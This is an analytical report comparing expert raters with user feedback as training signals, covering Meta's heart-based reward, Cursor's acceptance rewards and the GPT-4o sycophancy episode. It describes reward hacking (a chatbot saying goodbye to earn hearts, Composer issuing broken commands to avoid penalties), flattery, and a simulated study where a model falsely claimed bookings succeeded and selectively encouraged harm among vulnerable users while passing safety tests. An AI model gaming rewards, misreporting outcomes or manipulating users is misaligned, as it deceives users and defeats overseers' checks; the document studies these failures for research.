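The raters disagreed most about boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for a chatbot to recommend professional help without claiming to offer therapy. On this factor, C's scores averaged 2.1 and A's averaged 3.8.

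Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects principle rather than error. The interviews support this well for boundaries, but the case is weaker for harm. The researchers take C's high harm scores, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, to mean that C saw more danger than the others. But on their printed scales a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently saw the least danger and did not simply have the strictest outlook of the three.

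An ICC can also be low because the responses are alike. If nearly all of them are safe, V(responses) is small, and even minor disagreements can lower the ICC. C's harm scores suggest that this happened here, so the ICC of 0.186 for severity doesn't mean that psychiatrists would fail to recognise a dangerous response.

The results also don't carry over directly to RLHF. When raters choose between two answers, a stricter rater marks both down equally, so the strictness doesn't affect the choice. Paired comparisons would therefore remove some of the disagreement in the table, but not disagreement about what makes one answer better than another.

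### Are schools of thought factions?

Psychiatrists who disagree about how best to protect a suicidal person aren't factions in Madison's sense, because they share that aim.

But a school of thought can dominate a small panel by chance. If a third of psychiatrists hold a particular view, they will form a majority on 26% of randomly chosen panels of three, but on fewer than 0.1% of panels of 101. Madison's argument that a large republic contains too many interests for one to dominate applies better here than his argument for the filter.

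A whole profession may also share an interest, especially when its members rate a machine that could replace some of their work. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who didn't know who had written the answers rated AI and doctors' answers about equally, while a different group who did know rated the AI's answers lower. The comparison is loose because the groups were different. Developers can easily guard against this bias by hiding who wrote each answer.

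HealthBench's larger panel offers some evidence against fixed camps. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, which means few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the seven most extreme physicians' votes lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Camps could still exist if they divided only over certain kinds of case, because a physician who is strict on some cases and lenient on others looks average overall.

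Averaging treats the differences between schools as noise. When A gave a response a 4 for boundaries and C gave it a 2, the average was 3. On the psychiatrists' scale, a 3 describes a response with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, but neither A nor C had judged the response that way. A majority vote avoids this problem, but it lets the larger school decide, and training can then nearly eliminate the answers that the minority prefers.

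More raters would make the average more reliable. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, reaching an ICC of 0.75 would take about 14 psychiatrists like these for severity of harm and about 32 for boundaries. Developers would then have a reliable measure of the profession's average opinion, but that average still might not match any sensible way of treating patients.

Jafari and colleagues instead recommend that experts state their outlook before they start rating, that developers keep ratings from experts with different outlooks separate, and that the most disputed cases go to human review. A crisis line could then choose the outlook that suits its callers. Choosing is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, who can't know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

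Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and three raters can't support much more. Each outlook has a single representative, so the study can't separate a school of thought from one person's habits. The researchers chose the three raters, all trained in the United States, partly for their differences. Nobody rated the same response twice, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which clinicians rating medical answers agreed more closely, with an ICC of 0.43, compared with 0.27 for the psychiatrists' scores overall. To find out whether the three outlooks are common, researchers would need several psychiatrists who hold each one, and would need them to rate some responses twice.

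## The case for learning from millions of users

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had to judge what an invented person needed. Someone who asks a chatbot a real question knows why they asked, how much they understood beforehand and whether the answer helped. Supporters of mass user feedback think this knowledge is worth more than a rater's training. In their view, a paid rater only stands in for the people the developer wants to serve.

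Han and colleagues built Meta's system on this argument. They object that RLHF with paid raters optimises for "proxy preferences defined by researchers", and doubt that annotators still represent users once a product reaches a huge and varied public. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, add that users now ask about subjects hired raters may know little about, and call users "the best experts in judging the responses to their own queries".

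Users also bring tasks that a developer would struggle to invent. GitHub learned this when it built a model to predict a programmer's next edit. It first trained the model on finished code changes from its own projects, but the model tended not to edit unfinished code and performed worse than an ordinary language model. The finished changes didn't show abandoned attempts or moments when the right move was to change nothing. GitHub got a better model only after it recorded volunteers inside the company as they edited code.

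Feedback from users also costs the developer little, because people leave it in the course of using the product.

### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

Meta wanted a feedback signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. It chose the heart after comparing it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down. For each reaction, Meta compared new Meta AI users' first-day rates with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying active. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

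For someone with a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a chance of about 52%. The link is only a correlation. Meta controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images, but people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

Meta then trained a reward model to predict hearts. At the usual rate of about 0.1%, a million random responses would contain only about 1,000 with hearts, so Meta oversampled them to get 100,000 in its million training examples. Each example also contained up to ten turns of the conversation. On 5,000 later conversations, the model would score a response with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

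Meta used a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers to test how much accuracy a reward model loses by learning from single reactions instead of comparisons. It trained one reward model on the pairs and another on one answer from each pair, marked good or bad. The second was only 3% less accurate, and the gap narrowed with more data. But the labels came from people who had compared two answers, so the experiment suggests only that the single-answer format does little harm. It doesn't show whether users give hearts for good reasons.

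Meta then checked whether the reward model could predict how live users would react. Meta used the model to score the answers of ten successive chatbot versions to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the change in hearts when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.80 to 0.99, still indicates a close relationship. Meta concluded that it could use the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts.

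### The live test

In its main experiment, Meta trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). At each step the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. Hearts, helpfulness and safety each had their own set of prompts, so an answer that scored well for hearts didn't also have to score well for helpfulness.

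Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The heart counts below are calculated from the 0.1% baseline. The helpfulness and safety figures come from separate tests on fixed prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
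| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The 28% rise is solid, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 37%. The 9.7% rise is less certain, because its interval runs from 0.7 to 18.7%. Meta calculated both intervals as if every prompt came from a different person. Since one user can leave many hearts, the real uncertainty is greater, and the 9.7% rise could be chance.

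Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the milder version and 16% for the most heart-driven model. These percentages mean little because only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores matter. Adding ten points to every score would leave the gaps unchanged but shrink the 16% fall to about 2%. It is more informative that the most heart-driven model scored 0.25 points below the original. If that gap were the same on every prompt, the formula implies that a typical annotator would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. Against the milder version, the figure is about 52%. So by the annotators' standard, training for more hearts made the model modestly less helpful.

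The extra hearts came mostly from emotional conversations, such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot's tone grew more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but its answers stayed about the same length. Meta also found that its reward model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone and style. This benefit is much narrower than one would expect from the argument about proxies, since a heart captures very little of what users may know about what they wanted.

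### Why the model learned to say goodbye

In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often give one as a conversation ends. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. This is reward hacking, because the chatbot raised its score without improving its answers.

The version trained most heavily on hearts sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after each message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, since questions keep a conversation going.

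Saying "bye" earned the chatbot few extra hearts from real users. With the larger weight, it said "bye" in about 20,800 more responses per million. If those responses earned hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for only about 20 of the 280 extra hearts. The cheerful tone probably accounted for most of the rest. Meta's training rewarded predicted hearts, though, so the chatbot kept saying goodbye whether or not users gave it hearts for doing so.

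The reward model learned to mark down refusals, including valid ones, for a similar reason. People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down, even when the refusal is right, so nearly every refusal entered the training data as a failure. Filtering out the worst examples with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so Meta left them in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. This didn't fully work, as the table shows, although tripling the weight on hearts made safety no worse.

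Meta suggests rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. That should allow a farewell at the end of a conversation and discourage one in the middle. It would also give paid annotators a veto over what users like.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another Meta team, went further in that direction. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the person replied within ten minutes, but judged all of them unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to the clarifying question before it, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at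 the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, and the team linked this to the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

Nie and colleagues therefore used two of the signals, replies and thumbs-up, only to help choose which sample answers went into the training data. Paid, trained annotators supplied the main reward, even though the team's stated goal was engagement. The team still judged new versions by user behavior, in week-long live tests of how widely and how deeply people engaged with them. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did better than the one before, by up to 8.8% on breadth and 19.4% on depth.

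This team found users' prompts more useful than their clicks. In one live test, a model trained on prompts from users of the latest version achieved 10.6% deeper engagement than one trained on prompts from earlier versions. This supports the argument that users supply valuable tasks, regardless of who judges the answers.

### Finding the careful users

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. This produces paired comparisons, which heart reactions don't, but users in a hurry may click at random. The usual checks for carelessness don't work because a company can't tell users what to ask or make them repeat a question. Cai and Li propose a way to find the careless users without reading the answers.

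Their trick is to draw the two answers from models of unequal quality. A careful user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while a random clicker will choose it half the time. They write this as

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive person would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who is fully attentive. If μ is 0.98, then over 50 comparisons a user with an η of 0.98 will pick the stronger model about 48 or 49 times, and a user with an η of 0.2 will pick it about 30 times.

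The developer can't observe η, so Cai and Li estimate it with a standard procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. Start with a guess about how attentiveness varies across all users.
2. Use each person's choices to work out how attentive that person probably is.
3. Revise the overall guess to fit those estimates, and repeat until it stops changing.

The developer can then drop the least attentive users and train on the rest.

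However, a user's choices alone don't show how attentive they are. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly guessing with μ at 1. The developer needs some outside knowledge of μ, and Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons. The developer would then use a small trained team's judgments to decide which users to trust.

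Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the choices when a user was attentive, and the choices were random when attention lapsed. In one test, a model trained on everyone's choices beat the untrained model 63% of the time, and one trained on the choices of the most attentive 80% of users beat it 67% of the time. Across the four main tests, filtering improved the result by one to six percentage points. When users chose between answers from equally good models, filtering gained nothing because the method couldn't distinguish careful users from careless ones.

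These simulated users could differ from the reward model only through carelessness, but real people can also prefer different answers. Someone who likes the weaker model's shorter answers will choose it often, and the method will misclassify that preference as inattention. Like the screening of paid raters, the method risks removing opinions along with noise. Users also have to read answers from a worse model so that the developer can find out who is paying attention.

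### Learning from what users write

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, and those who do aren't a random sample. Many more people reply to the chatbot, and they can explain what was wrong, as in "I asked for yes or no only."

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train directly on such replies, without a reward model. They show the model the conversation again with the user's next message added, and measure how this changes the likelihood of each word in its original answer. Training then encourages the words that became more likely and discourages the others. In the yes-or-no example, the model would keep "yes" and learn to leave out the sentence after it.

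The team trained four small open models on 14,000 real conversations. One, Qwen3-8B, improved slightly on every benchmark. Its score for following instructions, for example, rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved a lot on general chat, from 37.9 to 46.1, but slipped from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard prompts that included maths and coding. The method doesn't require users to click anything, but it learns nothing from people who leave without replying. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the original collection ended after a single answer.

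Written feedback can also contain information the model doesn't have. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve answers with and without a user's feedback. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with feedback and 26% without it.

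These figures probably overstate the benefit of feedback, since "fixed" meant that an AI judge rated the new answer as having dealt with the user's complaint, and only one version had access to that complaint. When people checked a sample of these verdicts, they agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance. The researchers also ran a cleaner test, in which an AI model planted errors in good answers. The judge's verdicts were much more reliable there, and feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. But the model that planted the errors also wrote the feedback, so it had exact information about what was wrong, which real users often lack.

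The planted errors also revealed a problem with using AI to judge whether user feedback helps. In some cases, the larger model fixed the error only when it had the feedback. When the researchers showed the same judge both answers from these cases and asked only which was better, it chose the corrected one 54.6% of the time. A developer that relied on such comparisons could wrongly conclude that user feedback doesn't help.

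User feedback still needs sorting. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to separate complaints that should apply to everyone from personal ones, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. The model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as applying to everyone. The rest could help a chatbot adapt to one person but would make it worse for others.

### Accepting and rejecting code

User approval may reflect quality better in programming, because a programmer who accepts a bad suggestion soon has to repair it. Someone who gives a heart to a false but comforting answer may never find out that it was false.

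Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on these decisions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described the system in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing a key or ignore it. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

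0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Making no suggestion carries no penalty, which avoids one fault of Meta's hearts. Cursor sends each new version to users and collects fresh data for the next training step within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

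But a model can also raise its acceptance rate by avoiding anything difficult. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in live tests, where filtering out weak suggestions raised the acceptance rate but reduced the share of code the tool completed. In November 2025, GitHub's edit predictor showed 24.5% fewer suggestions after an update, and its acceptance rate rose by 26.5%. Together, these figures would mean that programmers accepted 4 to 5% fewer suggestions overall. That may still be an improvement for people who found the tool distracting, but the acceptance rate alone can't show whether it is.

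GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code, so suggestions that programmers soon delete do less to raise this measure. After data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would also train on the activity of individual Copilot users unless they opted out. This includes the suggestions they accept or modify and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Business and enterprise customers are exempt.

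Cursor has extended its approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor could release a version retrained on users' responses as often as every five hours. The paper argues that training can easily simulate a computer but not the person directing it. In live tests, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The retrained model was also 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the quality of its code.

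Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, had learned to ask fewer questions because they earned no hearts. Cursor changed the reward to address both of Composer's loopholes.

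Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users, because people who need working code won't put up with them for long. This is plausible when the failure is visible, such as when the model makes no edit at all. The argument is weaker when the code runs but contains a security flaw that the programmer hasn't noticed, because the code stays in the project and the training system counts it as a success.

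## Popular distortion: does approval reward what pleases over what is good?

Chatbot users, like programmers, can approve an answer without noticing its flaws, especially if it flatters them. The best-known case is OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which users had liked in tests.

### The GPT-4o update

Besides the new reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update included work on the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

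Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions of ChatGPT down to a handful and compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also did well on OpenAI's automated behaviour tests, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

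OpenAI's model designers also talk to each new version before launch to judge how it behaves. Accounts differ on how clearly they warned the company about HH. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries' sources say that the team found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Either way, OpenAI chose its users' approval over its testers' impressions.

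OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost immediately about the chatbot's absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

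The people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Flattery may also please people in a single answer but annoy them once they see how freely the chatbot gives it, and a thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

In Madison's terms, OpenAI's testers were a filter, but they could only advise. The company has since promised to block launches over problems that testers notice, even when the A/B results look good.

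### How much OpenAI blamed on users' ratings

OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account a few days later, it said only that the ratings had probably contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter internal conclusion, that OpenAI had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

Neither statement gives the weight of the new reward or compares the update with a version trained without it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The new reward is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI went back to a version from March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon described "the last couple of" updates, including the March one, as too sycophantic.

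OpenAI kept using user feedback. It said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it also scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy in live answers from the main GPT-5 model was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. The fall is large, although some of it may reflect a model that had learned to score well on the test, if OpenAI measured sycophancy in much the same way as it had during training. The system that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a question continued to learn partly from the answers users preferred.

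### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it, mostly for work, and 6% did both. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". Others objected mainly to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, but OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

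OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to recreate the model themselves. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger collection of posts, about 57,000 that the researchers could classify. About 15% were mainly about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and 11% were about petitions and other collective action.

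These users may have been making a mistake, or they may simply have preferred GPT-4o. Someone who finds a warm tone pleasant, or useful for writing fiction, isn't mistaken. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from answers that people make up when asked. A thumbs-up could easily be the second kind. A six-month campaign in which users gave reasons and put in some personal effort is much better evidence of a genuine preference.

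But a lasting preference can rest on a false belief. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including a man ChatGPT had told that he was living in a simulated reality. Someone in that position may value the chatbot because it agrees with them. A reasonable test is whether people would still approve of an answer once they knew how it had affected them.

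Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide some evidence on this from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used an AI classifier to identify three kinds of conversation among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down: those that could distort the user's beliefs, those in which the user handed moral judgments over to Claude, and those in which the user handed over personal decisions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average.

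The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where they had acted against their own values by following Claude's advice or using its words, often because they already regretted it. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". So approval seems to fall when people notice the damage, and they generally don't notice when they have adopted a false belief.

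This evidence is limited because users rated whole conversations and never rated a different answer for comparison. Sharma and colleagues also accept that some people may genuinely want to defer to an AI.

OpenAI has since partly separated tone from truth. It says feedback from GPT-4o's supporters shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style or adjust the chatbot's warmth. Users are the best judges of which tone they like, and a developer can follow their preferences on tone without letting them decide what the chatbot presents as fact. Commercial pressure can make the two harder to separate. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

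### A model that targeted 2% of users

Before the GPT-4o episode, researchers had simulated what training on user approval might do at its worst. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other AI models played the users and supplied the feedback. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations, marked them as good or bad according to this feedback, and retrained the model on the results. They used four settings:

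- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or turn violent, and approved when the chatbot supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The chatbot's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience and gave the chatbot better ratings afterwards, so it learned to leave out the risks.
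- **Politics.** Users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The researchers designed the feedback to reward bad behaviour, so these results show what training does with such feedback but not how often real people give it. In the therapy setting, they also tested a more realistic mixture, in which 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the other 98% rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups by their background information and encouraged harm only among the 2%. That information had described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model could still identify them when the researchers removed such direct hints.

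If the chatbot had to give everyone the same answer, the 98% would protect the 2%, because harmful encouragement would lose far more approval than it gained. Once the chatbot can tell users apart, it can please the 2% without losing anyone else's approval. The majority never rates the answers the minority receives, so it doesn't protect the minority even when it is large and has good judgment, the case in which Condorcet's theorem favours a crowd.

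The harm was also hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% such users scored about the same as before training. Those tests didn't include the cues that set off the behaviour.

Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who judge conversations they took part in are an exception, because what they type can reveal who they are. Williams and colleagues note this of Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers.

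Most paid raters also have no personal stake in the answer, but a user who rates a chatbot's opinion of his own business idea does. Madison wrote in Federalist No. 10 that the law lets nobody act as "a judge in his own cause", since a personal stake distorts the verdict.

Some more recent models do agree more readily when given information about the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on messages from invented users, many of whom made false or doubtful claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The experiment doesn't show that user feedback caused this behavior.

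### A veto over user feedback

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they mixed in data from ordinary safety training, which included the judgments of Anthropic's crowdworkers. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful answers in the therapy setting. But it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the remedy had worked.

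The other remedy was closer to Madison's filter. A second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and could veto it before it entered the training data, however much the user had liked it. The researchers tried several versions of the veto:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a written set of principles
- a five-point scale of harm, with a veto for anything above 2
- a penalty for vetoed answers, which otherwise simply dropped out of the data

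The veto often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best and none worked reliably. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking at all, which the veto model was worse at detecting. In the therapy and politics settings, the veto model detected and removed most of the harmful answers, but the chatbot still learned from the remaining borderline cases to give harmful answers.

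A veto of this kind removes the worst answers, but training still rewards whichever of the remaining answers please users most. Meta's chatbot, which learned to say goodbye because users responded to farewells with hearts, would pass most tests for harm. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, would presumably do better. But a developer probably also needs to reward good answers directly, as OpenAI did when it scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy.

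Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the kinds of harm they had studied, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored the answers with the reward model. Selecting the highest-scoring answers barely changed the rate of harmful answers. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but the reward model didn't discourage the harm either. The comparison is loose because the users had rated real conversations and the reward model scored artificial ones.

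### Paid raters like agreement too

Paid raters may not be judging their own cause, but they still tend to reward agreement. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma, who later led the Claude study, and other researchers examined existing human preference data. They found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*.

Raters can also approve a wrong answer because it is persuasive. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others that tested real people instead of simulated ones. It found that RLHF could teach models to mislead paid raters into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

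In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues made a similar comparison using three existing datasets. One contains the judgments of Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers, who chose the more helpful answer as if the request were their own. Another comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from different models. The third, Community Alignment, was designed to capture annotators' different values, and had annotators in five countries compare four answers at a time. An AI grader that had matched human judgments about 92% of the time in tests scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user.

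| Raters | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Chose the more agreeable answer when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The last column, calculated from the other three, shows that when one answer was more agreeable than the other, crowdworkers and users both chose it 59% of the time. On this evidence, paying people to rate answers doesn't by itself remove their preference for agreeable ones.

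Much of that preference for agreement is harmless, because users are often right and a good answer should then agree with them. The groups differed more where agreement was a mistake. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena users preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Crowdworkers preferred it by only 3.4 points, and annotators in five countries preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. The researchers reported such results for any group of more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100 the margin of error would be about 13 points either way.

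The users' margin rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while the crowdworkers' fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This is the best evidence here for paid raters, since it suggests that they become more careful when mistakes matter, while users become less careful. But the groups judged different questions and answers, which may partly explain the contrast. Chatbot Arena's users also chose to visit a website for comparing models, so they may differ from people who leave a thumbs-up in an ordinary chat.

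Even a small liking for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim with probability p and otherwise corrects it. If training pushes only weakly towards high scores, then approximately

change in p = β × p(1 − p) × (average score for agreeing − average score for correcting)

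where β again sets how strongly training favours high scores. Sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections, whoever the raters were. For example, take a model that agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and raters who prefer the agreeing answer 59% of the time. In the idealised model of training described earlier, with the same score for every agreeing answer and the same score for every correction, the model would agree 26% of the time at a β of 1 and 61% of the time at a β of 5. A model that knows the subject well is safer. If it had agreed only 1% of the time to begin with, it would reach about 6% at a β of 5.

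Stronger training can amplify sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average. If a few flattering answers score exceptionally high, training can favour them over a larger number of good corrections. A developer that checks only average scores could miss this. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before training.

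Written standards can create the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and social harmony, because they were likely to favour sycophancy, and asked an AI model to write grading instructions for each. One instruction for social harmony was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model with an AI grader that followed these instructions. On average, the copies agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% for a copy trained with neutral instructions and 36.9% for copies whose instructions favoured the opposite qualities. The effect is small, and 20 randomly chosen qualities gave mixed results. But a trained team would face the same problem if its developer told it to reward supportive answers without also telling it to reward corrections.

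### The comparison that would settle it

None of these studies isolates the effect of who does the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared existing ratings without training models on them. Meta trained on hearts but not on another group's judgments of the same answers. OpenAI changed several things at once.

A better experiment would start with real questions in which users state a claim that researchers can check, leaving out dangerous subjects. For each false claim, the researchers would prepare two answers of similar length and warmth, one that agrees and one that corrects the user. They would include true claims as well, so that raters couldn't do well by always choosing the correction. Four groups would then judge the same pairs:

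1. the users who asked the questions
2. other users, who see the conversation but have no stake in it
3. paid raters with no instructions about flattery
4. paid raters with a written standard that tells them to mark it down

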